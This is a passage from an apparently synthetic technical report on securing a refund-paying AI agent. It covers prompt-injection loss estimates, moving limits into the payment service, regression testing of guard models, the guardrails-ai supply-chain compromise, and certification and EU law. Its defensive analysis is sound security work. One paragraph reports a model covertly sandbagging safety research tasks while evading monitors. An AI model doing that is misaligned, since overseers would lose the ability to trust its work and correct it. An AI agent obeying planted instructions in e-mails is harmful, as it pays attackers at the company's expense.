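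If the check fails closed, staff who face a long queue will be tempted to turn it off, and they may forget to turn it back on. The bypass should therefore expire automatically after an hour or so, and the agent's refund limit should drop while the check is off.

### The refund agent redesigned

The agent can currently make payments of up to 500 euros without approval. If both purchased guardrails missed all ten planted instructions each day, the company could lose 5,000 euros a day, or 1,825,000 euros a year. Losses could be even higher because nothing limits the number of attacks. An attacker who found a wording that always worked could send 1,000 e-mails in one night and take 500,000 euros.

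The new design moves the limits into the payment service, where neither the language model nor the guardrails can change them:

- The agent sends only an order number. The payment service looks up the amount, pays it to the card the customer used, and allows one refund per order.
- The agent can read only the orders of the customer who wrote the e-mail.
- The service pays refunds of up to 50 euros automatically if a record supports them, such as a warehouse scan of the returned goods. It stops when the day's total reaches 12,000 euros.
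- It also pays claims without such a record, for example for a broken cup, but only up to 20 euros each and 200 euros a day in total.
- Everything else goes to staff.

The table shows the worst loss from automatic refunds if both purchased guardrails miss every attack, assuming attackers can't forge the company's records.

| Design | Ten attacks in a day | 1,000 attacks in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Current limit of 500 euros | 5,000 euros | 500,000 euros |
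| Limit of 50 euros | 500 euros | 50,000 euros |
| Limit of 50 euros and a daily total of 12,000 euros | 500 euros | 12,000 euros |
| Full redesign | 200 euros | 200 euros |

The daily limit on total refunds doesn't stop a slow drain of ten attacks a day, because it has to leave room for honest refunds. The check against records does limit the drain, because it leaves attackers only the small allowance for unsupported claims. If they emptied that allowance every day, the company would lose 73,000 euros a year. If staff investigated whenever the allowance ran out three days in a row, the company would lose only about 600 euros before they looked.

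The guard model is still useful in this design because it keeps attackers from using up the allowance each morning, which would send honest customers with broken cups to the staff queue. But the company no longer has to prove much about it, and a detection rate of 60% or 70% might be good enough.

This makes more honest customers wait for a person. If 60 refunds a day go back to staff at two minutes each, the company also needs two hours of staff work a day that it had hoped to save.

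Staff make mistakes too. According to Foord and colleagues, an operator's response to an alarm can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk in layer of protection analysis. The response counts only if the alarm is independent of the control system and the operator has enough time and an effective action to take. A reviewer with 200 false alarms a day may not have enough time.

If all ten attackers asked for 500 euros and staff wrongly approved one request in ten, the company would lose 500 euros a day, more than it would lose through the automatic route. A second reviewer could in theory reduce that to 50 euros. But two people who read the same convincing e-mail tend to believe the same story, and if half of their mistakes had this common cause, the loss would be about 260 euros. The company would do better to show the second reviewer only the order, the delivery record and the customer's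 photographs, without the e-mail.

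## Updates, withdrawn versions and compromised releases

The refund company can test its guardrails and limit the damage when they fail, but the suppliers will keep changing them. After an update, a guardrail may catch a new kind of attack, miss one it used to catch, or crash the program that loads it. In May 2026, one release of a guardrail library contained an attacker's code.

### What aviation requires after a change

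Under AC 20-148, the FAA's circular on reusable software, a component that changes even slightly loses its acceptance letter and must be accepted again within a new project. Engineers determine how much work this takes through a change impact analysis, which identifies what the change affects and which tests they must repeat.

They trace the change from the requirements through the design and code to the tests. They also check that the program has enough memory and processor time, that data still passes correctly between components, and that the change hasn't weakened the separation between partitions. A new compiler setting also counts as a change. The circular's warning signs include having less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of the time budget left.

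If the supplier of an operating system rewrites one routine that reads files, the analysis might show that 40 of the system's 2,000 tests involve that routine. Engineers then repeat those 40 and a sample of the rest. They can't narrow the list this way for a guard model, because retraining may change its verdict on any text, so they have to repeat every test. Doing so could require test flights for an aircraft component, but it takes an afternoon of computing for a guard model, so the company can skip most of the analysis.

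An integrator who changes a component without the supplier's help becomes responsible for all the objectives that apply to it. If the refund company fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 on its own e-mail, it would be responsible for the whole model under this rule.

Under the circular, integrators also report problems in service to the supplier and to the authority that wrote the acceptance letter. The FAA may issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, for a system that contains the component. The supplier, its customers and the FAA then have to work out what the directive means for other aircraft, and the component may lose its reusable status. The refund company could tell Meta that Prompt Guard 2 misses instructions in Polish invoices, but under the terms on which it downloaded the model, it has no reason to expect that other users would hear about the problem.

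### Five kinds of change to a guardrail

| Change | Who decides | What the company can see | What it should test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights for the guard model | The company, by downloading them | A new file with a new checksum | Detection and false alarms for every kind of text |
| New cut-off | The company | Its own settings | Nothing, if it kept the scores and can recount them |
| New category of harm | The supplier | A new label in the output | False alarms, and the code that reads the labels |
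| New library release | The company, or its installer if nobody fixed the version | A version number and the changed code | Failure behaviour and default settings |
| New detector behind a hosted address | The supplier | Possibly nothing | Everything, once the company notices |

OpenAI's free moderation service, which scores text and images for 13 categories of harm, is an example of the last row. OpenAI says in its current guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

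Recalibration matters because a cut-off is only meaningful for the model that produces the scores. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes an earlier upgrade that changed the scores to reflect how likely a text was to match a category. Suppose a typical threat scored 0.6 before such an upgrade and 0.9 afterwards. A website that blocked texts above 0.5 would block the threat in both cases, but one with a cut-off of 0.8 would start blocking it only after the upgrade. The upgrade also added categories, which would have made code that blocks whatever the service flags stricter but had no effect on code that checks a fixed list of categories.

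The usual defence is pinning, which means requesting one exact version. OpenAI offers model snapshots that let a developer "lock in a specific version", and its current moderation model has a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. However, the evidence for a pinned version gets older. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives test results from the day of release, with no newer datasets. OpenAI published it in June 2026, twenty months after the model came out, so the upgrades may be less frequent than "continuously" suggests.

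According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI Moderation*, the any-guardrail library calls "omni-moderation-latest" by default, so a company that keeps the library at one version still gets whichever model OpenAI has put behind that name. Leaving the name out can be worse. In a forum post, *Choose the latest Moderation model*, a developer shows that a request without a model name went to an older model, which did not flag a question about who could help with a murder. The response named the model that produced it, so an integrator can record that name with every verdict and raise an alarm when it changes. The refund company can't do this with Amazon's filter, which has no version label.

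### A regression test for a new version

A regression test checks whether a new version fails at something the old one could do. For a guard model, the company needs enough attacks in its private test set to distinguish a real fall in the detection rate from random variation.

Suppose the company wants to notice a fall from 90% to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding a fall of this size. If each version gets its own set of attacks, the number needed per version is:

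n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, and 7.85 comes from the two probabilities the company chose. The result is 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 attacks per version.

The company can manage with fewer if both versions see the same attacks, because then only the texts on which they disagree matter. If b is the share that only the old version catches and c the share that only the new one catches:

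n ≈ 7.85 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

In the last column of the table, the new version catches 2% of attacks that the old one missed.

| Fall in detection rate | Different attacks for each version | Same attacks for both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | About 200 each | About 110 |
| 90% to 85% | About 680 each | About 280 |
| 90% to 88% | About 3,840 each | About 1,180 |

The test itself is simple:

1. Keep the cut-off, the library and the code that opens attachments as they are, and change only the guard model.
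2. Run the same attacks through both versions and count the disagreements.
3. Compare the difference between the two counts with 1.96 times the square root of their sum. If 20 attacks are caught only by the old version and six only by the new one, the difference is 14 and the limit is about 10, so the fall is probably real.
4. Read the 20 lost texts to see what they have in common.
5. Do the same with harmless texts.

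The hosted filter's old version may no longer exist when the company wants to compare it with the new one. The company can still run the test if it stored the old version's verdicts along with the texts.

An unchanged overall detection rate can hide a serious loss. If the new version catches ten more attacks in English and ten fewer in Polish, the rate stays the same, but attackers can get in more easily through Polish customers' mail. The company therefore has to check each language and format separately, which requires more test attacks.

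OpenAI reported a change of this sort in its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, which did worse work on some safety research without saying so (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, 2026). On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no such gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, although staff had seen the model abandon working solutions. A single average coding score would not have shown the gap. The refund company can use the same method by testing pairs of texts that differ in one respect, for example the same planted instruction in an e-mail and in a spreadsheet.

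### Noticing a change that nobody announced

The company could run the full test on the hosted filter every day, but at a 5% false alarm rate it would investigate about 18 changes a year that had not happened. It would take less work to check first whether anything has changed and run the full test only if it has.

Researchers have developed ways to detect changes in hosted language models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared text from 31 hosted copies of Meta's Llama models with text generated from the weights that Meta had published. Eleven of the copies behaved differently. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test, which repeatedly asks for a single word or part of a word and tracks the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. It can detect one step of fine-tuning. For services that don't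 reveal probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which the model finds two answers almost equally likely, so that even a small change to the model tends to alter the output.

Both ideas suit a filter that returns scores. The company could send the same 40 texts every morning, some of them close to the cut-off, and record each score. After a few weeks it would know how much the scores normally vary. If many scores moved more than that on the same day, Amazon probably changed something, and the company should run the full regression test.

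The 40 texts need to include every language and file format the company accepts, since a change to the Polish detector might not affect any English scores. The check also works less well with services that return only a few levels, because the underlying score can change a lot without changing the level. The company also can't tell from a shift in the scores whether the filter got better or worse.

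### The guardrails-ai release of 11 May 2026

Guardrails AI publishes a popular Python library, guardrails-ai, which checks the inputs and outputs of language models. Developers install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. Snyk's *guardrails-ai* dates version 0.10.0 to 3 April 2026. An attacker released version 0.10.1 at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May.

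The attacker had stolen an employee's access token for GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* summarises the maintainers' account of what followed. The attacker used the token to start automated jobs in several of the organisation's repositories. The jobs exposed the secrets the project used to publish its software, and the attacker used those secrets to upload the new version.

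SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) compares the malicious version with the one before it. The only change was 15 lines the attacker added to a file that runs whenever a program loads the library. On Linux, those lines downloaded a second program from the attacker's site and ran it. The attacker didn't disguise the code, so anyone who read the file could have spotted it. But installing the package didn't run the code, so an automated scanner that only installed it would have seen nothing unusual.

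SafeDep could not recover the second program. According to *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), Google's entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, the package stole credentials and used them to spread to other packages. It was part of a campaign that hit more than 170 packages, including Mistral AI's software for developers.

Security researchers identified the release within about two hours, and PyPI put the project in quarantine. The maintainers' advice is in OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026):

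- Go back to version 0.10.0.
- Treat any machine that installed 0.10.1 as potentially compromised.
- Replace every credential that someone could reach from that machine, including cloud keys and access tokens.
- Look for unauthorised jobs or repositories in the GitHub account.

The maintainers also cancelled all keys for two of their own services on 13 May. They reported seeing no requests from version 0.10.1 to their systems and no evidence that user data had left through them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the malicious code contacted the attacker's site and did not need to use the maintainers' systems.

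According to the advisory, the affected users are those who installed the package on 11 May. The release appeared at three in the morning on 12 May in Warsaw, so a Polish company that searched its logs for installations on 11 May, local time, would have found none.

A clean version, 0.10.2, followed on 4 June. MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), the entry in the international CVE list of vulnerabilities, came out a day later, 25 days after the attack. The maintainers could write to customers with accounts, but they presumably had no list of everyone who had downloaded the library. The FAA's scheme requires such a list, which would have let the maintainers warn every user within hours.

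For the refund company, a malicious guardrail library would be worse than one that misses attacks. The library runs inside the agent's program, so it can read whatever the agent can, including the password for the payment service. A thief couldn't do much with a password that only allows refund requests within the service's own limits, but could do much more damage with one that also opens the customer database.

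### Pinning, checksums and waiting

Any of the three usual precautions would have kept version 0.10.1 out.

| Practice | Version 0.10.1 | What could still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Always install the newest version | Installed by any build during those two hours | |
| Fix the version at 0.10.0 | Kept out | A malicious file added to release 0.10.0 |
| Fix the version and the checksum | Kept out | A malicious release that the company picked itself |
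| Wait three days before installing anything | Kept out | Malicious code that nobody notices within three days |

Without any precaution, the risk depends on how often the company rebuilds its software. If it rebuilt once a day at a random time, it would have had about an 8% chance of installing a malicious version that was available for two hours. If it rebuilt every hour, it would certainly have installed that version.

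Many developers install the newest version automatically. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a similar attack that spring on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. The malicious versions were available for two hours and 32 minutes and had more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimates from this that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were not pinned to a specific version.

Until recently, a developer who pinned only the version number might still have installed malicious code, because an attacker with the right credentials could add a new file to an old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and knows of nobody who had used this method. Pinning a checksum as well prevents the attack completely, because the installer refuses any file that doesn't match. But a matching checksum proves only that the file hasn't changed since the checksum was recorded.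 A developer who chose version 0.10.1 on the evening of 11 May and recorded its checksum would have pinned the attacker's code.

A lock file records the versions and checksums of all the packages that a program needs, including those that other packages require. Willison (2026) used pip 26.1, a release of Python's installer, to make a lock file for just two packages, and it ran to 519 lines. That release also lets developers set a minimum age for new packages.

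Waiting before installing a new release can help because people usually find malicious releases quickly. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided those eight. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that those who wait depend on others to be hit first. That is partly true. In the LiteLLM case, PyPI acted after 13 reports from worried users, and some of those reports might have come later if everyone had waited. But SafeDep's automated system detected the May campaign by scanning new packages, which doesn't require any victims. Waiting also delays fixes for known vulnerabilities, so PyPI recommends pairing it with a scanner that lets security updates through.

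After the attack, even companies that had pinned a safe version could not install it from PyPI, because the quarantine hid the whole project. StableBuild's *guardrails-ai* shows that the old, harmless version 0.1.3 was unavailable there from about 12 May. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that PyPI's developers had considered quarantining single releases but put it off because they expected such cases to be rare. During the quarantine, the maintainers told users to install 0.10.0 from GitHub. A company that kept its own copy of every package it uses would not have needed to do this.

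The same precautions work for model weights. In July 2026, an intruder got into some of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts Llama Guard 4. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. A company that had recorded its guard model's checksum before the intrusion could check in a few seconds whether the model had changed.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

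A supplier can also do damage by accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

In its own analysis, published that August, CrowdStrike traced the crash to a small file of detection data. The file used 21 input fields, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing field, Windows crashed. Earlier files of the same type had worked because none needed the last field, so several months of normal operation had not revealed the fault. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many machines could no longer start properly, and someone had to repair them by hand.

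Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the Falcon program, but not on detection data, which CrowdStrike sent to everybody at once. The company treated this data as less risky than code and wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing detection data in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive it.

The supplier of a hosted guardrail is in much the same position when it adds attack patterns or retrained weights. If such an update broke the filter, a refund agent that fails closed would only delay refunds.

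### When a version disappears

A pinned version works only while the supplier keeps it running. In April 2025, OpenAI announced the end of its older text moderation models, and it switched them off on 27 October. An add-on for Drupal, a system for building websites, used those models. According to Drupal (2025), a developer posted a fix for the add-on on 4 December. By then, sites that hadn't made their own changes had been without the old models for 38 days, despite six months' notice. They may have published unchecked text in that time, depending on how their code handled the error.

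Notice periods have exceptions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice period "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Microsoft's *Model retirements* lists some hosted models with a retirement date but no deprecation period before it.

A government can also force a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Neither model was sold as a guardrail, but a company that used one as a judge would have lost its guardrail for 19 days.

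If the refund company's staff had to replace such a judge by checking all 500 daily refunds, at two minutes each, the work would take about 17 hours a day, or more than 300 hours over the 19 days. In the redesigned agent, refunds that the warehouse records support could continue, because the order check doesn't depend on any model. The company could also test a second guardrail in advance and keep its cut-off and test results on file.

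If a supplier goes out of business, downloaded weights are only a partial substitute for the records that aviation suppliers must preserve. The refund company could keep running Prompt Guard 2 if Meta abandoned it, but without Meta's training data nobody could correct it the way Meta would have. If the supplier of a hosted filter closes, the company can neither run the filter nor correct it.

### Patching quickly and testing carefully

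An old version of a guardrail is well tested against old attacks, while a new version may stop more recent ones but hasn't been tested in the company's agent. In aviation, the old version mostly stays in use until the evidence for the new one is complete. That makes less sense for a guard model, because attackers keep learning how to get past it.

Suppose that three of the ten daily attacks use a new wording that always gets past the current version, and the supplier releases a version that stops it. If the company tests the new version for two weeks, 42 of these attacks get through, which could cost 2,100 euros at 50 euros each. If it installs the new version untested, and detection of the other seven daily attacks falls from 90% to 85%, it could lose about 6,400 euros over a year before anyone notices. With the regression test, the company can decide within a day, at a cost of about 150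 euros. The conflict between updating quickly and testing first is therefore much milder than in aviation for a model the company runs itself, provided that the test set already exists.

One way the company can reduce the remaining risk is to run the new version alongside the old one, so that both process real e-mail but only the old one's decisions take effect. With almost 10,000 harmless actions a day, a rise in false alarms shows up almost at once. A fall in detection takes longer to notice, because it would take 28 days to collect 280 real attacks. Running the versions side by side therefore complements the private test set but can't replace it.

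For urgent patches, the company could run both versions and hold a refund if either one flags the e-mail. This would catch everything the old version would have caught, plus the new wording. It would also raise more false alarms, up to the sum of the two versions' rates, but staff could probably tolerate that for a week.

A staged rollout sends a small share of the work to the new version first. If 5% of e-mails go through it, a fault that makes it crash on ordinary attachments, the kind of failure CrowdStrike had, will appear within hours and affect few customers. But the new version would receive only one attack every two days, so the rollout shows almost nothing about how well it detects attacks.

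Rollback means returning to the old version when the new one performs badly. The company has to keep the old weights, library, settings and cut-off together, because an old model with a new cut-off is another untested combination. It should also decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback, such as 300 false alarms in a day. Rolling back reopens any hole that the update closed. It also doesn't undo a theft, so companies that returned to guardrails-ai 0.10.0 still had to replace their credentials. The company can roll back the hosted filter only if Amazon keeps the old version available.

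The order check in the payment service also makes changes in the guard model matter less. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a method for systems in which a complex part works alongside a part so simple that it may have no faults at all. If the system fails only when both parts fail, an assessor can put the chance of failure on a demand at no more than:

C + (1 − C) × A × B

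A is the chance that the complex part fails, B is the assessor's estimate of the chance that the simple part contains a fault, and C is the chance that a common cause makes both fail. The formula is based on the worst case, in which a simple part that contains a fault fails whenever the complex part does.

In the refund agent, the guard model would be the complex part and the order check the simple one. Suppose that A is 10%, B is 1% and C, which includes forged warehouse records, is 0.1%. About 0.2% of attacks would then succeed, or seven a year out of 3,650. If a bad update raised the guard model's miss rate to 15%, about nine attacks a year would succeed. Without the order check, the same update would raise the number of successful attacks from 365 to almost 550. The formula covers only refunds that the company's records can settle, so claims for broken cups still need their own daily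 limit.

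## Certificates, contracts and legal responsibility

The refund company can't fully examine the guardrails it buys or stop the suppliers from changing them. It could look for a certificate from someone who has examined them, or a contract that makes the supplier pay when a guardrail fails. Plant owners use both. For guardrails in 2026, most certificates cover how the supplier is managed, and standard contracts leave the customer with almost all of the loss.

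### What a SIL certificate covers

IEC 61508 has no requirements for certificates, so anyone can issue one in any form, covering the whole standard or only a few clauses. The 61508 Association recommends that a certificate identify the product's hardware and software versions, the safety functions the certifier examined, the highest SIL they can support, the limits on use and the safety manual.

A certificate's scope can be very narrow. The *IEC 61508 Assessment* of the DeltaV SIS control system, by the certifier exida, lists individual part numbers, such as KJ2201X1-EA1 for a relay module. If a plant installed a relay module with an unlisted number, its certificate would be genuine but wouldn't cover that module. Compilers and software modules may have their own certificates, so an integrator may need to check several certificates against what it has installed.

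Even with the right parts, the certified SIL is only a maximum. The association warns that some configurations of a certified controller may not support any SIL, and that figures on a certificate may describe the best case.

Some certificates cover a safety management system rather than a product. exida (2022) issued one to the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs for that of one product group in Mannheim. The certificate lists the next audit as due by 31 October 2025, so a buyer who sees it in December 2026 should ask for the result.

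The left-hand column of the table shows what a certificate for a guard model might contain. Both columns are invented.

| Conditions on the certificate | What the refund company does | Within scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1, identified by checksum | Fine-tunes version 2.1 on its own e-mail | No |
| Full-precision weights on a graphics processor | Compresses the weights to run on a cheaper machine | No |
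| Cut-off of 0.9 | Keeps the library's default of 0.5 | No |
| English and German | Accepts English and Polish | English only |
| E-mail text of up to 512 tokens | Also checks attachments | Short e-mails only |
| The agent stops if the model returns an error | Logs the error and pays | No |

The certificate would still be valid because the certifier's findings about version 2.1 would still be true. But a single departure, such as the different cut-off, means the company can't use the certified detection rate for its own agent.

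### When a certificate can replace the buyer's own survey

Nuclear operators have also had trouble getting access to suppliers. In commercial-grade dedication, they normally survey how the maker developed a digital device. In NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital I&C Subcommittee* (2022), an NRC engineer explained that most makers were very reluctant to admit a customer who wanted only a handful of devices, and a consultant to the committee called it "a lot of overhead for not much revenue".

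Makers open their designs to certifiers because they want SIL certificates for markets outside nuclear power. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, therefore wrote NEI 17-06, a procedure for using those certificates in nuclear plants. The NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (Regulatory Guide 1.250, issued 3 November 2022) endorses the procedure with clarifications, but nobody is required to use the guide.

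The certificate can replace only the survey of dependability, which covers qualities such as reliability and sound development. Steps 4 and 6 below come from an early draft of the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 17-06* (2017).

1. The buyer works out which SIL its application needs.
2. It checks that a recognised national body has accredited the certifier, and that the accreditation covers IEC 61508.
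3. It dedicates the certifier's service, which means verifying the quality of the certifier's work as it would for any other purchase. Somebody has to observe the certification process every three years.
4. In its order, the buyer asks for the certificate, the limits on use, and notice of anything that threatens the certifier's accreditation.
5. It asks the certifier whether the certificate is genuine and still valid.
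6. On delivery, it checks that the device matches the certificate.
7. It verifies the device's physical and performance characteristics in the usual way.

Several buyers can share the work in step 3, but each remains responsible for the result. The NRC doesn't let an operator rely on another operator's dedication of the certifier if the other operator did it for its own purposes.

The NRC examined the accreditation process because the certifier's judgement would replace the buyer's. If a certifier did poor work, many plants could install devices with the same undetected weakness. In comments on a draft, NRC staff asked how the accreditation rules compared with an ordinary survey. They also watched the American accrediting body assess exida in 2021.

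*Comparison of an ISO 17065 Accreditation to a Commercial Grade Dedication* lists six ways in which a certifier's service could fail. For example, its staff could be unqualified, the maker could supply wrong information, or the product could change without the certifier's knowledge. ISO 17065, the international standard for certifiers, deals with most of these. The document leaves open how an accreditation team can judge whether the certifier's technical method is sound. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 17-06 Changes* (2021) adds a checklist to compensate.

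The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, supported the guide but noted in *Draft Regulatory Guide 1.250* (2022) that, although a certificate can establish the dependability of one device, the guidance lacks context for complex protection systems with several independent channels. The refund company would face a simpler version of this problem, because even a perfectly certified guard model can't check an attachment that the agent's code never sends to it.

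The guide also endorses only the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Once certifiers start using the third edition, buyers will have to check that its dependability requirements haven't changed in substance.

Under a scheme like this, a certifier could survey Meta, which the refund company can't do. But Meta gives the model away, so it has less reason to pay for a survey than a company that sells controllers does.

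### The duty to report defects

American nuclear law also covers defects discovered after delivery. The rules are in Part 21 of the federal energy regulations, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, which is available online in the eCFR.

A supplier of safety parts for nuclear plants must evaluate any departure from the agreed requirements that could create a substantial safety hazard. It may be unable to do this because the hazard can depend on how a plant uses the part. According to the eCFR, it must then tell its customers within five working days of reaching that conclusion, so that they can do the evaluation. A responsible officer of the company must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of defects.

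Part 21 exempts suppliers of ordinary commercial items, who may not know that a part is going into a reactor. Whoever dedicates the item must evaluate and report defects and keep records that an inspector can check.

No similar duty applies to guardrails in general. Suppose a researcher tells the hosted filter's supplier that instructions hidden in Polish PDF invoices always get through. The supplier can't know whether this matters to the refund company. If three of the ten daily attacks use the method and each takes 50 euros, the company could lose 1,050 euros in the week before a five-day notice arrives. If it never hears about the problem, it could lose almost 55,000 euros in a year.

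### Certificates and tests for guardrails

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check that the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. AWS announced in November 2024 that it had received accredited certification covering Bedrock and several other services.

That certificate is comparable to the one for Pepperl+Fuchs's management system. It could provide some evidence for the change-control row of the refund company's dedication plan, because an auditor has examined the supplier's procedures. But it doesn't show how many planted instructions the filter misses, and the filter can still miss many even if the supplier's procedures are excellent.

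Other schemes do test products, though usually whole AI systems. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, combines an audit of a company's controls with repeated technical tests of its AI agent. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses its AILuminate benchmark to grade chat systems on how often they give harmful answers. A guardrail may improve either result, but the result applies to the whole system.

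| Scheme | What it assesses | Ties a guardrail version to a detection rate? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The supplier's management of AI | No |
| AIUC-1 | A company's controls and its AI agent | No |
| AILuminate | The answers of a whole chat system | No |
| Research tests such as Young's and Fomin's | Individual guard models | Yes, for one set of attacks, but without a certificate |
| Suppliers' own tests | Their own guardrails | Sometimes, but without independence |

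None of the certificates here gives a measured detection rate for a named version of a guardrail. Young and Fomin measured named models, but nobody is responsible for repeating their tests when a supplier releases a new version.

Antivirus testing shows that such a scheme can work. Independent laboratories such as AV-TEST have for many years published detection and false alarm rates for named versions of antivirus products, repeating the tests every few months with new malicious files. A guardrail certificate would also need to expire quickly, because attackers keep changing their methods. A laboratory could test popular guardrails on fresh attacks every two months and publish the version, cut-off, languages and both error rates. The refund company would still have to test guardrails on its own mail, but it could use the published results to choose products and notice when one gets worse.

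### European law on components

Several European laws deal with components from other companies, but they would do little to help the refund company with its guardrails. The table applies if the company is in the EU and uses the agent only in its own business.

| Law | Date | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Probably not high-risk |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Not part of such a product |
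| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Not a machine |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 | Covered only if the company sells the agent |
| New Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Does not cover the company's own loss of money |

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products, because standards and assessment bodies weren't ready (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

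**Safety components.** An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product. The amended definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a component has a safety function only if the provider intended it to prevent or reduce such risks. A system intended only for convenience or efficiency has no safety function.

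This differs from IEC 61508, where engineers start with the hazard and ask what prevents it. A guardrail supplier could describe its product as a tool for improving answer quality, even though a customer uses it to stop a robot from obeying dangerous instructions. The second half of the definition might still cover the guardrail, because its failure could hurt somebody. The refund agent's guardrails protect only money, and the agent isn't part of a regulated product.

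**Suppliers' duties.** Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A company that buys a hosted filter for an agent that ranks job applicants could therefore demand such an agreement from December 2027. The refund company couldn't, even if it bought the same filter. None of the eleven changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI* amends Article 25.

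The duty doesn't apply to suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A library such as NeMo Guardrails should be exempt because its licence is permissive. Prompt Guard 2's status is less clear because Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, such thresholds are incompatible with an open-source licence. Meta might therefore have to make an agreement with the maker of a hiring agent, though nobody has tested this in court.

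Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The regulation's explanation gives no minimum detection rate. The provider of the image generator has to meet this standard even if another company made the guardrail, so it has good reason to ask that company for test results.

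**Machines that learn.** The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Makers can assess most other machinery themselves. A camera system that keeps learning to recognise people in a warehouse, and stops a robot when it sees one, would clearly need independent assessment. It is less clear whether the rule covers a trained model whose weights never change after delivery.

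The AI Act's detailed high-risk rules will not apply directly to machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP (2026) notes that the regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full until then, although standards for AI under the regulation aren't yet available. For aircraft, the Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components.

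**Security of components.** Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that sells a product containing software must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free ones. For example, it could check a component's update history and known vulnerabilities, or run extra security tests. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains that component. It must also report vulnerabilities in its product that attackers are already exploiting, sending the authorities a first warning within 24 hours.

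If the refund company sold its agent to other shops, these duties would give it a legal reason to watch for releases like the malicious version of guardrails-ai. But the company could meet them without discovering that its guard model had a low detection rate. A guard model that misses half of all attacks may be a poor defence and still leave the product no less secure than it would be without one.

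The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. Neither can exclude this liability by contract. The directive compensates individuals for harm such as injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, so the refund company can't use it to recover wrongly paid refunds and depends on its contracts instead.

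### What standard contracts offer

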